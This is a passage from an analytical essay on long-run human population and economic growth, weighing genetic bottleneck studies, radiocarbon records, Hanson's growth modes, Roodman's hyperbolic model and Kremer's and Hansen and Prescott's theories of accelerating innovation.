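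Hawks and his colleagues made a weaker claim for steady growth than Hanson's curve might suggest. In the University of Michigan's *Study puts 'Eve theory' of human evolution to rest*, they say that genetic data do not disprove simple exponential growth since a population low two million years ago, and that many details remain unclear. They were confident, however, that the human species had never become small again.

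### Did the human population crash 900,000 years ago?

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that their ancestors had numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Before the population crashed, there had been about 98,000, according to The New York Times (2023).

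Their program, FitCoal, counts how many of the sampled genome copies carry the newer variant at each place where the genomes differ. Some variants appear once, some twice, and some in nearly everyone, and the proportions depend on how large the population was at different times in the past. FitCoal searches for the population history that best reproduces these proportions.

Very different histories can produce nearly the same tally. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) argued that this had misled FitCoal. They constructed a history with a mild decline and no crash, whose tally closely matched the one expected from Hu's crash. When they simulated genomes with that history and tried to recover it, two other programs got it roughly right, but FitCoal produced a sharp crash. They also pointed out that the original study had found the crash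 only in African populations. Africans and non-Africans shared their ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should appear in both. In *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) fitted the data with and without the crash, and the fit was worse with it.

The original team replied in July 2026 with *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026). The paper reports that in a test against ten billion simulations, FitCoal's expected tally matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi, the program Deng's group had used to construct its alternative history, was off by a factor of about 100. FitCoal also recovered a population crash from simulated data that contained one, which mushi failed to do. The team now finds no significant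 difference between African and non-African populations.

This answers the objection about Africa and casts some doubt on Deng's construction. But a program that detects real crashes may also report false ones, and the reply does not explain why Cousins and Durvasula got a better fit without a crash. The evidence against the crash still looks stronger.

If it did happen, Hanson's foraging curve is badly wrong, because it shows the population rising from about 280,000 to 400,000 during those same years. In some human groups, the total population is about three times the number of breeders. At that ratio, 1,280 breeders would mean fewer than 4,000 people. To reach 4 million by 10,000 BC, the population would have had to double every 80,000 years, almost three times as fast as Hanson's foragers did.

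Other genetic work also conflicts with a smooth rise. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) assumes that effective population size fell from 100,000 to 10,000 and uses the data only to date the fall, to about 980,000 years ago. The methods may not work further back in time. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* treats an apparent collapse 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago as a probable artefact of inaccurate dating. At 25 years per generation, that is 1.5 to 2 million years ago, around the date of Hanson's earliest point.

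### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

For the last 15,000 years, archaeologists have a better source: the number of radiocarbon-dated samples from each century. People leave behind charcoal, bone and other datable material, and larger populations leave more of it, so the counts are a rough guide to how population rose and fell.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, collected 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. They converted each date into a spread of possible calendar years, added the spreads together and corrected for the greater loss of older material to decay and erosion. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the total grew by 0.041 ± 0.003% a year, or 0.053% without the correction. Published estimates for Europe, where people were farming or taking it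 up, show about the same rate. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not raised long-term population growth, and that something common to the whole species, such as climate or biology, had kept the rate near 0.04% everywhere.

This fits poorly with Hanson's growth modes. At 0.04% a year, a population doubles in about 1,700 years, which is within a factor of two of the doubling time in his farming mode and about 130 times faster than in his foraging mode. If foragers could grow that fast, growth may have sped up when the climate became warm and stable after the last ice age, and farming may have been another result of that change.

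The evidence that the rate was constant is weaker. As an independent check, Zahid and colleagues used HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, and found average growth of 0.043% a year between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago. McEvedy and Jones's figures for almost the same period also average 0.04%, but growth in them was 0.004% a year before 5000 BC and 0.07% after it. An average over ten thousand years can therefore hide a sixteenfold speed-up. HYDE's compilers put the error in their estimates for the period at 100%, so the database could hardly rule out such a speed-up. Zahid and colleagues used version 3.1. The compilers have updated it several times since, most recently in version 3.5, which Klein Goldewijk (2025) released as *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*.

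Several regional studies found that population growth sped up when people in the region began to farm, a question that comparing Wyoming with Europe also leaves open. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reports that the share of immature skeletons in European cemeteries rose after farming arrived, which is a sign of growth because a larger share of the dead are young in a growing population. Radiocarbon dates also showed faster growth, and the two measures were significantly correlated. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a considerable change in the growth rate to about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming.

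### Booms and crashes inside the averages

Both findings can be true, because the bursts did not last. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites to track activity in the central Mediterranean. Activity began to climb about 8,100 years ago and peaked around 7,500 years ago. It then declined for a thousand years, and a long series of abrupt peaks and troughs followed. In *Palaeodemographic modelling supports a population bottleneck during the Pleistocene-Holocene transition in Iberia*, Fernández-López de Pablo, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2019) found a similar reversal among foragers, whose population grew exponentially as the climate warmed towards the end of the ice age and then went through a bottleneck.

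In the Wyoming and Colorado data, population stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the long-run trend about 90% of the time, but over single centuries it rose or fell more than ten times as fast as the trend. Zahid and colleagues ran a thousand simulations of perfectly steady growth and could not reproduce swings that large.

Average growth over a long period reveals little about innovation. For example, a population that grows by 0.5% a year for two centuries becomes 2.7 times as large. If a famine or epidemic then kills 60% of it, the population is only 8% larger than at the start, and average growth over the two centuries is 0.04% a year. If the disaster kills 50% instead, the average is 0.15%, almost four times as high, even though innovation was the same in both cases.

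Anthropologists have reason to think that something like this happened. Recent hunter-gatherers have enough surviving children for their numbers to grow, but if their ancestors had kept that up, the world would have filled long ago. Michael Gurven and Raziel Davison studied ten populations of hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers to find out what would keep such groups from growing. According to Andrea Estrada's account for UC Santa Barbara, slightly lower fertility and higher mortality in the past, combined with periodic catastrophes, could explain the lack of growth.

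Steady slow growth would in any case have required implausibly precise control of births. Zahid and colleagues calculate that women with the survival rates of modern hunter-gatherers need 4.11 births each for a population to grow by 0.04% a year. At 4.15 births, the growth rate doubles. No custom could hold births that close to a target for seven thousand years, so deaths must have risen whenever births did, as Malthusian theory predicts. The long-run growth rate therefore measures how fast the food supply expanded, minus losses from disasters.

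### Which parts of the picture survive

Errors in the ancient figures change the estimated size of the jumps in growth rate surprisingly little. In the figures Hanson used, population grew from 5 million in 5000 BC to 720 million in 1750, doubling about every 940 years. An error in the starting figure has a limited effect on this doubling time because it is spread over seven doublings.

| Era | Change to the data | Doubling time |
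|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 1,000 people in 2,000,000 BC instead of 10,000 | 166,000 years |
| Foraging | 100,000 people instead of 10,000 | 374,000 years |
| Farming | half as many people in 5000 BC | 830 years |
| Farming | twice as many | 1,090 years |
| Farming | eight times as many (Blaxter) | 1,600 years |
| Industry, 1950 to 2000 | no allowance for new goods | 18 years |

Even with the least favourable combination of estimates, average growth was about a hundred times slower among foragers than in the farming era. The recent economy, which doubled every 15 to 18 years, grew 45 to 110 times faster than the farming economy. Even without these estimates, average growth in the distant past must have been very slow, because a population growing by 0.04% a year for 100,000 years would grow more than 200 quadrillion-fold.

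The evidence does not support treating foraging as a growth mode, in the sense of a long period of roughly constant growth. Three data points of two different kinds cannot establish a constant rate, and the better evidence from the last 15,000 years shows forager populations growing quickly and crashing. Growth rose enormously at some time between the middle of the ice ages and the first cities, but the link between this first jump and farming is less certain than the jump itself. A milder climate or fewer catastrophes could explain part of the rise, and that part would not be due to innovation.

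## Did growth jump between modes or accelerate continuously?

Hanson describes the rise in growth rates as two shifts, one to farming and one to industry. In the rival description, growth accelerated continuously. The growth rate may always have depended on the size of the economy, so that each increase in output made the next one come a little sooner. Farming and industry would then be two stretches of a single curve that looks flat for a long time and then steep.

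### The equation and its date of infinity

The curve follows the equation for hyperbolic growth, where *y* is the size of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

To solve it, follow *y*^(−*B*) instead of *y*. This quantity shrinks as the economy grows. Raising *y* to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power, so *y*^(−*B*) changes at the rate −*B* × *s* × *y*^*B*. Multiplying that rate by the quantity itself gives the change per year:

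yearly change in *y*^(−*B*) = −*B* × *s* × *y*^*B* × *y*^(−*B*) = −*sB*

The two powers of *y* cancel, so *y*^(−*B*) falls by the same amount every year. A line that falls steadily has to reach zero, and when *y*^(−*B*) is zero, *y* is infinite. From a starting size *y*₀, this takes

*T* = *y*₀^(−*B*) ÷ (*sB*) years

At any earlier time *t*, the size and growth rate are

*y* = (*sB* × (*T* − *t*))^(−1/*B*)

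growth rate = 1 ÷ (*B* × (*T* − *t*))

Rearranging the last line gives a rule of thumb: the years left before infinity equal 1 ÷ (*B* × the current growth rate). An economy that grows by 1% a year and has a *B* of 0.5 has 200 years left.

| *B* | Growth rate after output doubles | Growth rate after output rises 1,000-fold | Years to infinity if the first doubling takes a century |
|---|---|---|---|
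| 0 | unchanged | unchanged | never |
| 0.55 | 1.46 times as high | 45 times as high | 315 |
| 1 | twice as high | 1,000 times as high | 200 |

If *B* is 0, *y*^(−*B*) is always 1, so there is no date at which *y* becomes infinite. For any *B* above 0 there is such a date, and the exact value of *B* only determines how strongly growth responds to size.

### From von Foerster to Roodman

Von Foerster's population curve of 1960 has a *B* of almost exactly 1. He and his students gave their date a margin of five and a half years either way, and the curve typically missed their 24 population estimates by about 7%. They fitted population as a function of time. In 1993 Kremer instead estimated how fast population grew from each date to the next, given its size at the start, and got a *B* of 1.22 for the period up to 1960.

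Roodman, who did his work at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), objects that Kremer's method treats each error in isolation. In a hyperbolic economy shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the population also slows the growth that follows. Roodman therefore puts the shocks into the equation:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + *δ* + a random shock

The constant *δ* allows for steady losses, such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills. A new shock arrives at every instant, so the equation describes many possible histories instead of one. Roodman handles the shocks with mathematics that economists use to price stock options. Of the twenty histories he simulated for Coefficient Giving, all starting in 10,000 BC, one reached infinity by 3000 BC and others had not reached it by AD 5000.

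To estimate *B*, Roodman calculates how probable each figure for world product was, given the figure before, and chooses the constants that make the whole sequence most probable. For the period since 10,000 BC, the estimate is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. That is eleven standard errors above zero, the value for exponential growth. In half of the simulations starting from its 2019 level, world product reaches infinity by 2047.

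| Data | *B* | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: since 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with ancient output divided by up to 2.7 | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with ancient output multiplied by up to 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Since 1,000,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Since 1,000,000 BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
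| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Large errors in the ancient figures hardly affect the result, but data from the last two decades do. Adding nineteen more years of data moved the date at which the projection reaches infinity from 2031 to 2047, a delay of about ten months for each year added.

Roodman does not expect infinite output and adds natural resources to one simulation to show what might prevent it. Output takes off as before, then uses up the resources and collapses.

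### Where the curve misses

The table below compares growth in Roodman's series with growth along two smooth curves: a hyperbola that uses his estimates (a *B* of 0.552 and infinity in 2047) without shocks or losses, and Hanson's three-mode CES fit. Hanson's data include DeLong's allowance for new goods, which I removed by subtracting 0.7 percentage points from annual growth after 1800.

| Period | Roodman's series, growth per year | Hyperbola | Hanson's three modes |
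|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005% | 0.019% | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.24% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.50% | 0.42% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1950–2000 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

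Both curves follow a rise of several hundredfold in the growth rate, but neither fits the data well in every period. The hyperbola's growth rate is almost four times too high before 5000 BC, about three times too high in the first millennium AD, and too low in the nineteenth century. After 2000, growth rises on both curves but fell slightly in the data.

Roodman tested whether random shocks could explain such misses. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated what could come next, and compared the real figure with the simulations. If the model were right, the real figures would be scattered evenly across the simulated range. In the results he gives for Coefficient Giving, world product in 1820 is at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. If the model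 were right, the chance of any given three figures in a row landing in the top tenth would be one in a thousand, and Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past. All four figures since 1990 are low in the simulated range.

The model also works poorly when extended to the distant past. When Roodman starts it in one million BC, it gives a 97.8% probability that the economy never takes off. When he starts it in 10,000 BC, takeoff is almost certain. One set of constants can't easily produce both a million years of almost no growth and the growth since. Roodman prefers the later start, partly because he thinks language changed how technology spread some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. His preferred curve therefore leaves out nearly all of Hanson's foraging era, and with it the largest contrast in growth rates that a single equation would have to fit.

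### Hanson's test of the hyperbola

Hanson had compared the two descriptions twenty years earlier. His best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for each of his own models.

The comparison favored Hanson's models, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three (*s*, *B* and the final date). Extra numbers always allow a closer fit, and Hanson applied no penalty for them. But a penalty alone would not have changed the result. Under a common one, the Bayesian information criterion, the penalty for five extra numbers is 5 × ln 54, or about 20 points. Cutting the average error from 10% to 1.8% improves the score by about 54 × ln 31, or 185 points, because the squared error falls roughly 31-fold.

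That calculation assumes 54 independent errors, but Hanson's are correlated. They are mostly slow waves around his curves, so a point above the curve usually has neighbours above it too. The data therefore contain far fewer than 54 separate tests.

A more serious weakness is that Hanson fitted output as a function of the date. If bad luck delayed a hyperbolic economy by ten years, output in AD 1000, a millennium before it was due to become infinite, would be about 2% lower. Four years before that due date, with Roodman's *B*, the same delay would lower output almost tenfold. A hyperbola without shocks will therefore fit the recent figures badly even if growth depended on the economy's size throughout. Hanson's result is good evidence against a hyperbola without shocks, but weak evidence against Roodman's version, which includes them.

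Roodman's statistical test rejects exponential growth at one constant rate for all of history, but Hanson never proposed that, so the test doesn't address his model. A fair comparison would add random shocks to Hanson's modes, as Roodman's model already does for its own growth path, and then score both models on how probable they make each figure, given the one before.

### Steps and a curve with the same slope

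Even that comparison would be difficult, because the two descriptions imply the same average relation between size and growth. In a hyperbola, *B* is the number of times the growth rate doubles for each doubling of output. One can calculate the same ratio for Hanson's steps.

| Hanson's model | Doublings of output | Doublings of the growth rate | Implied *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES: foraging, then the shift to farming | 8.9 | 7.9 | 0.89 |
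| CES: farming, then the shift to industry | 7.6 | 7.2 | 0.95 |
| Four-term sum: from farming to industry, through the 58-year term | 10.7 | 5.8 | 0.54 |

The last row covers nearly the same period as Roodman's preferred data, and its 0.54 almost equals his 0.55. Jumps between growth modes and continuous acceleration can share the same start and end points, so a slope calculated from only those points will be the same for both.

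If Hanson's steps continued in the same proportions, they would reach infinity in a finite time, as the hyperbola does. Roodman points out that each mode would be so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into that time. To tell the two descriptions apart, we can check whether growth also sped up between the shifts.

### Did growth speed up during the farming era?

The farming era is the best test, because it was long and the economy grew enormously during it. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.073% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.083% a year from AD 1 to 1500. If output had followed the hyperbola, the growth rate would have more than tripled, from 0.045% to 0.16%. The nearly constant rate favours Hanson, but it depends heavily on the output estimate for AD 1. If output that year was a third lower than the estimate, the two rates become 0.065% and 0.11%, which is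 a real acceleration.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains that at least as well as a long-standing trend. Using population figures up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that *B* was between about −0.2 and 0.5, and exponential growth is well inside that range.

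In the comments, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against a *B* of 1, whereas any *B* above 0 makes growth accelerate and reach infinity at a finite date. The objection is fair, since Garfinkel's range excludes 1 and narrowly excludes Roodman's 0.55, but comfortably includes 0.3 and 0.4. Roodman also objected that the models' fit can't be compared without first stating how the errors behave. He still found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and particularly liked the radiocarbon studies Garfinkel had collected, in which growth sped up at different times in different regions. But he wanted a simple theory that would produce such episodes.

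Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended continuous acceleration at greater length. He observed that population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. Nobody believes it grew 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1, as it would have at that pace, so growth must have sped up. The argument is sound, but Hanson's shift to farming falls within those ten thousand years and would explain the speed-up equally well. Christiano also conceded that the population figure for AD 1 could easily be wrong by enough to remove the apparent speed-up.

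His argument about the years since 1500 is stronger. Growth rose throughout those five centuries, which have the best data, and a set of separate exponentials fits that rise poorly. Garfinkel answered that a transition spreading from country to country would look messy. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised populations in the Old World, a one-off gain that need not belong to any trend. Hanson's own solution is a shift to industry that takes about 430 years, which is so slow that it is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration.

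Garfinkel argued for distinct eras on the grounds that people lived very differently in them. Foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much property, while farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep draft animals. Modern economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Christiano thought that having so many causes made a jump less likely, because causes that change at different times add up to a smooth rise. Garfinkel replied that many of them changed within the same few centuries and may have triggered one another. They disagreed less about farming, as Christiano accepted that growth could jump when people began to produce more food than they found.

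Garfinkel, who does not insist on three exponentials, thinks the most likely alternative to the hyperbola is that growth in each early era was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling, which later rose. This matches the booms and crashes in the radiocarbon record better than Hanson's smooth modes do.

### Nielsen's claim that there were no transitions

At the other extreme, Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, denies that there was any takeoff. When *B* is 1, one divided by the population falls in a straight line, as the solution above shows. Nielsen plots this reciprocal for the world since AD 1000 and finds that the points lie close to such a line. A straight line has no point where a takeoff begins, so he regards stagnation followed by sudden growth as an illusion, and thinks the theories of it explain something that didn't happen.

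Nielsen is right that the usual graph misleads, because any hyperbola drawn on ordinary axes looks flat and then nearly vertical, even though nothing special happens at the bend. But a good overall fit can hide a change of pace. His formula gives a population of 1.04 billion in 1820, almost exactly the accepted figure, but 680 million in 1700, when the usual estimate is about 600 million. Population therefore grew by 73% between those dates on the usual estimates, compared with 53% under his formula.

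Nielsen also reports breaks. He finds a massive change from faster to slower hyperbolic growth between about 500 BC and AD 500. In Africa, the line becomes four times steeper around 1870, which he calls a transition from one hyperbola to another.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

The clearest departure from the hyperbola is recent. Von Foerster's curve implies population growth of more than 2.1% a year from about 1980 onward. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to Coefficient Giving. Population had been ahead of the curve, so it did not fall behind until around 1993, though Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has it still ahead in 1994. By 2019 the curve had passed 20 billion, while the actual population was 7.7 billion.

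The immediate cause was a fall in births, from 4.97 per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. For most of history, extra output had led to more people, but it no longer did. Roodman cites the theory that advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

Output growth held up better, partly because poorer countries such as China were catching up, but it stopped accelerating. World product grew about 14-fold between 1950 and 2019, so with a *B* of 0.55 its growth rate should have roughly quadrupled. Instead, growth averaged 3.9% a year up to 2000 and 3.6% after that. By the rule of thumb, for output to reach infinity in 2047, it would have had to be growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. At the actual rate of 3.6%, the date moves to around 2070, and it will keep receding as long as growth doesn't speed up.

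In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, so the length of a slowdown should be measured in doublings of output rather than years. By that measure, the slowdown since 1950 is long enough to count against a ten-thousand-year pattern, although Coefficient Giving notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Output has doubled nearly four times in those seventy years, compared with little more than half a doubling in the slow first millennium AD.

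Growth that levels off after a shift is what we would expect from a growth mode, but among Hanson's models it fits only the four-term sum. Under his preferred CES fit, growth should still be rising, so the slowdown is evidence against both that model and the hyperbola.

### Predictions that could separate them

A large disaster would be one way to test which view is right. If world output halved, the growth rate afterward would be about a third lower under Roodman's equation, because the rate depends on the size of the economy. In a growth mode, the rate would stay the same unless the economy fell below whatever threshold had made the mode possible. There is no good historical example, since even in the century of the Black Death, world product in Roodman's series fell by only 4%.

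Before 1500 the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact, so if growth was hyperbolic, each should have grown at a rate set by its own size. Roodman considered fitting a separate curve to each, but the estimates for the Americas are too few and too uncertain, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that its curve is nearly the same as the world's.

The evidence since 5000 BC leans towards a few shifts between modes rather than continuous acceleration. Growth hardly rose over six thousand years of farming, surged in the nineteenth century and has not sped up since the 1960s. But the data for the farming era are poor, and the acceleration between 1500 and 1950 was gradual enough to fit either view. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, leans slightly towards continuous acceleration. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the past a reasonable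 but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, and suggests that better data might reveal a mixture of the two. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a more cautious position, based only on the fact that growth rose a great deal and not on any detailed model of why.

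## How can growth speed up when nobody gets better at innovating?

The growth rate rose several hundredfold, whether in jumps or smoothly. On the accumulation account, which Hanson favours, this did not require people to get better at finding new methods. Growth could have sped up because more people were looking for them, because a method that had long been improving became good enough to use, or because the economy grew past a threshold below which faster growth was impossible.

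### More people, equally inventive

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) derives accelerating growth from two assumptions: population adjusts to the level technology can support, and each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and any number of people can use each one, so a new plough takes no more work to invent for ten million farmers than for ten.

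Let *p* be the population and *A* the level of technology, with a fixed amount of land. Output is

output = *A* × *p*^*α*

where *α* is below 1 because land is limited. Dividing by *p* gives

income per person = *A* × *p*^(*α* − 1)

In a Malthusian economy, population rises or falls until income is back at its subsistence level, *m*. Setting income equal to *m* and solving for population gives

*p* = (*A* ÷ *m*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

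As in the CES formula, the power multiplies the growth rate, so

growth rate of *p* = growth rate of *A* ÷ (1 − *α*)

The term 1 − *α* is land's share of output, and Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of it. If the share is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

If each person produces ideas at a constant rate *g*, and each idea improves technology by the same percentage, then

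growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

Putting the last two equations together gives Kremer's result:

growth rate of *p* = (*g* ÷ (1 − *α*)) × *p*

Population growth is proportional to population, even though *g* never changes. This is the hyperbolic equation with a *B* of 1.

It is a strong assumption that every idea brings the same percentage gain, because each idea must then add more to *A* as technology advances. Kremer also considers the case in which each idea adds a fixed amount to *A*, so its percentage effect shrinks as *A* grows. Growth then rises with population to the power *α*, or about two thirds, so a population ten times as large grows 4.6 times as fast. The acceleration is weaker, but it does not require every idea to bring the same percentage gain.

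China and India had enormous populations and, for a long time, little modern research. Kremer suggests that poor people may have less opportunity to invent, so crowding more people onto the same land could reduce invention. If land's share of output is a third, crowding would reduce total invention only if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. But over the long run, population grew because technology had improved, and income per person stayed roughly level. Small countries can also use ideas invented elsewhere, which is why Belgium is rich.

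In Kremer's main estimate, each additional billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to yearly population growth. For the 720 million people alive in 1750, that implies growth of 0.38% a year, close to the 0.45% in his data. For the 5 million people alive in 5000 BC, it implies less than 0.003% a year, about a thirteenth of the 0.034% in the data. Something besides population size seems to have helped early farming populations grow.

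In Kremer's simple model, the whole economy's rate of innovation rises, but the number of innovations per person and per unit of search stays the same. His fuller model also explains why the acceleration ends. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children.

### A natural experiment at the end of the ice age

If more people produce more ideas, isolated regions with more people should have advanced faster. Kremer tested this by comparing five regions that had almost no contact with one another after rising seas flooded land bridges around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. He assumed that all five began with similar technology and the same population density, so larger regions began with more people.

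By 1500, these isolated regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120 if size had no influence.

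He also used his equation to predict population densities, choosing the rate of invention that gave the right answer for the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The equation correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania would hardly change, but it predicts less than a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. Starting with more people in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises the predicted density to about 0.2. Kremer also suggests that American farming may have been a cluster of inventions that made one another easier to find, which would be a small jump within his smooth model.

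The rate of invention is a bigger problem. The Old World reaches its actual density by 1500 only if each billion people add 3.35 percentage points to annual growth, over six times Kremer's main estimate from world population. The Old World would then have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500, but his data show world population growing by 0.25% a year over the following century.

The ranking is better evidence than the densities, but it has another possible explanation. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and more climates to try them in. Five regions are too few to separate that advantage from the effect of having more inventors.

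### Do larger populations have better tools?

Anthropologists have looked for the same effect in many more societies. Joseph Henrich theorizes that learners copy the most skilled person they know, usually do slightly worse, and occasionally do better. If one learner in a thousand surpasses the teacher, a group of 100 learners produces an improvement about once every ten generations, while a group of 10,000 produces ten per generation. A small group may also lose skills faster than it improves them. Kremer notes that Tasmanians once made bone tools but later stopped.

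In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd tested the theory on ten Pacific societies. They counted the types of fishing tool each society used around the time of early European contact, which ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, and scored the tools' complexity. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16. Societies with smaller populations had simpler fishing technology.

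Other tests found no effect of population. In a study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups, the risk of running out of food explained their tools instead. Kline and Boyd object that such studies ignored contact between neighbours on the same continent, which lets a small group draw on the ideas of a large one. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, by Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), ignored contact too and still found an effect in 40 groups of farmers and herders. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues conclude that the earlier results are probably all valid, and that population affects some societies' tools but not others'.

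In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Dwight Read argues that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support the theory. Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticise the mathematical models behind it in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). The Tasmanian example is also in doubt because, according to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making canoes, clothes and stone tools, which are more complex.

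That last paper also reports an experiment in which paper planes flew further over successive generations of participants when each person had one model to learn from, but not when they had two or four, perhaps because more examples overloaded their memory. So access to more ideas doesn't guarantee better ones, though we can learn little about populations of thousands from groups this small.

Even a reliable correlation between population size and better tools would not establish which causes the other. In a Malthusian economy, better tools feed more people, so large populations would have better tools even if their size had no effect on invention. The evidence that larger populations invent more is therefore suggestive, but much weaker than Kremer's simple derivation might lead readers to expect.

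### A faster-improving method becomes worth using

Kremer's mechanism speeds growth up gradually. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott 1998) shows how growth can jump without any change in the pace of invention. The model economy has two ways of making the same product. The "Malthus" technology, which resembles family farming, needs land, labour and capital. The "Solow" technology, named after the growth theorist Robert Solow, resembles factory production and needs only labour and capital. Both are available from the beginning, and both improve at constant rates.

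Hansen and Prescott set the rate for farming at 3.2% per 35-year generation, or 0.09% a year, to match English population growth of about 0.3% a year before 1800. They set the rate for factories at 51.8% per generation, or 1.2% a year, to match growth in income per person since the Second World War.

People start using factories when a unit of output costs less to make there than it is worth, at the wages and capital costs that farms already pay. The condition is

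factory productivity > (*r* ÷ *θ*)^*θ* × (*w* ÷ (1 − *θ*))^(1 − *θ*)

where *w* is the wage, *r* is the cost of renting capital and *θ* is capital's share of factory output, 0.4. As long as everyone farms, population growth absorbs each improvement, so *w* and *r* stay constant and the right-hand side never changes. The left-hand side grows by 1.2% a year and must eventually overtake it.

A small calculation of what happens next keeps both rates of improvement and land's share of 0.3, but leaves out capital and holds population growth at 0.3% a year. At the start, a factory worker would produce only half of what a farm worker earns.

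| Year | Factory output per worker (original farm wage = 1) | Workers in farming | Total output | Growth per year since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 100 | |
| 35 | 0.76 | 100% | 111 | 0.3% |
| 70 | 1.15 | 62% | 126 | 0.4% |
| 105 | 1.75 | 16% | 179 | 1.0% |
| 140 | 2.65 | 4% | 288 | 1.4% |
| 175 | 4.03 | 1% | 479 | 1.5% |

Growth rises fivefold within about a century, although neither method improves any faster than before. At first, factory improvements have no effect on output because nobody uses factories. Once workers move to factories, the same improvements raise output across the economy. In Hansen and Prescott's full model, farming's share of labour and capital falls below 1% within three generations, and investment eventually raises growth in income per person to about 2% a year.

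The model also predicts that land will lose value relative to output as production comes to depend on it less. American farmland was worth 88% of a year's national output in 1870 and 9% in 1990.

This model has no inventors, and each method improves on a fixed schedule, so none of the three rates of innovation rises. Growth speeds up because a rising share of the economy benefits from the faster schedule.

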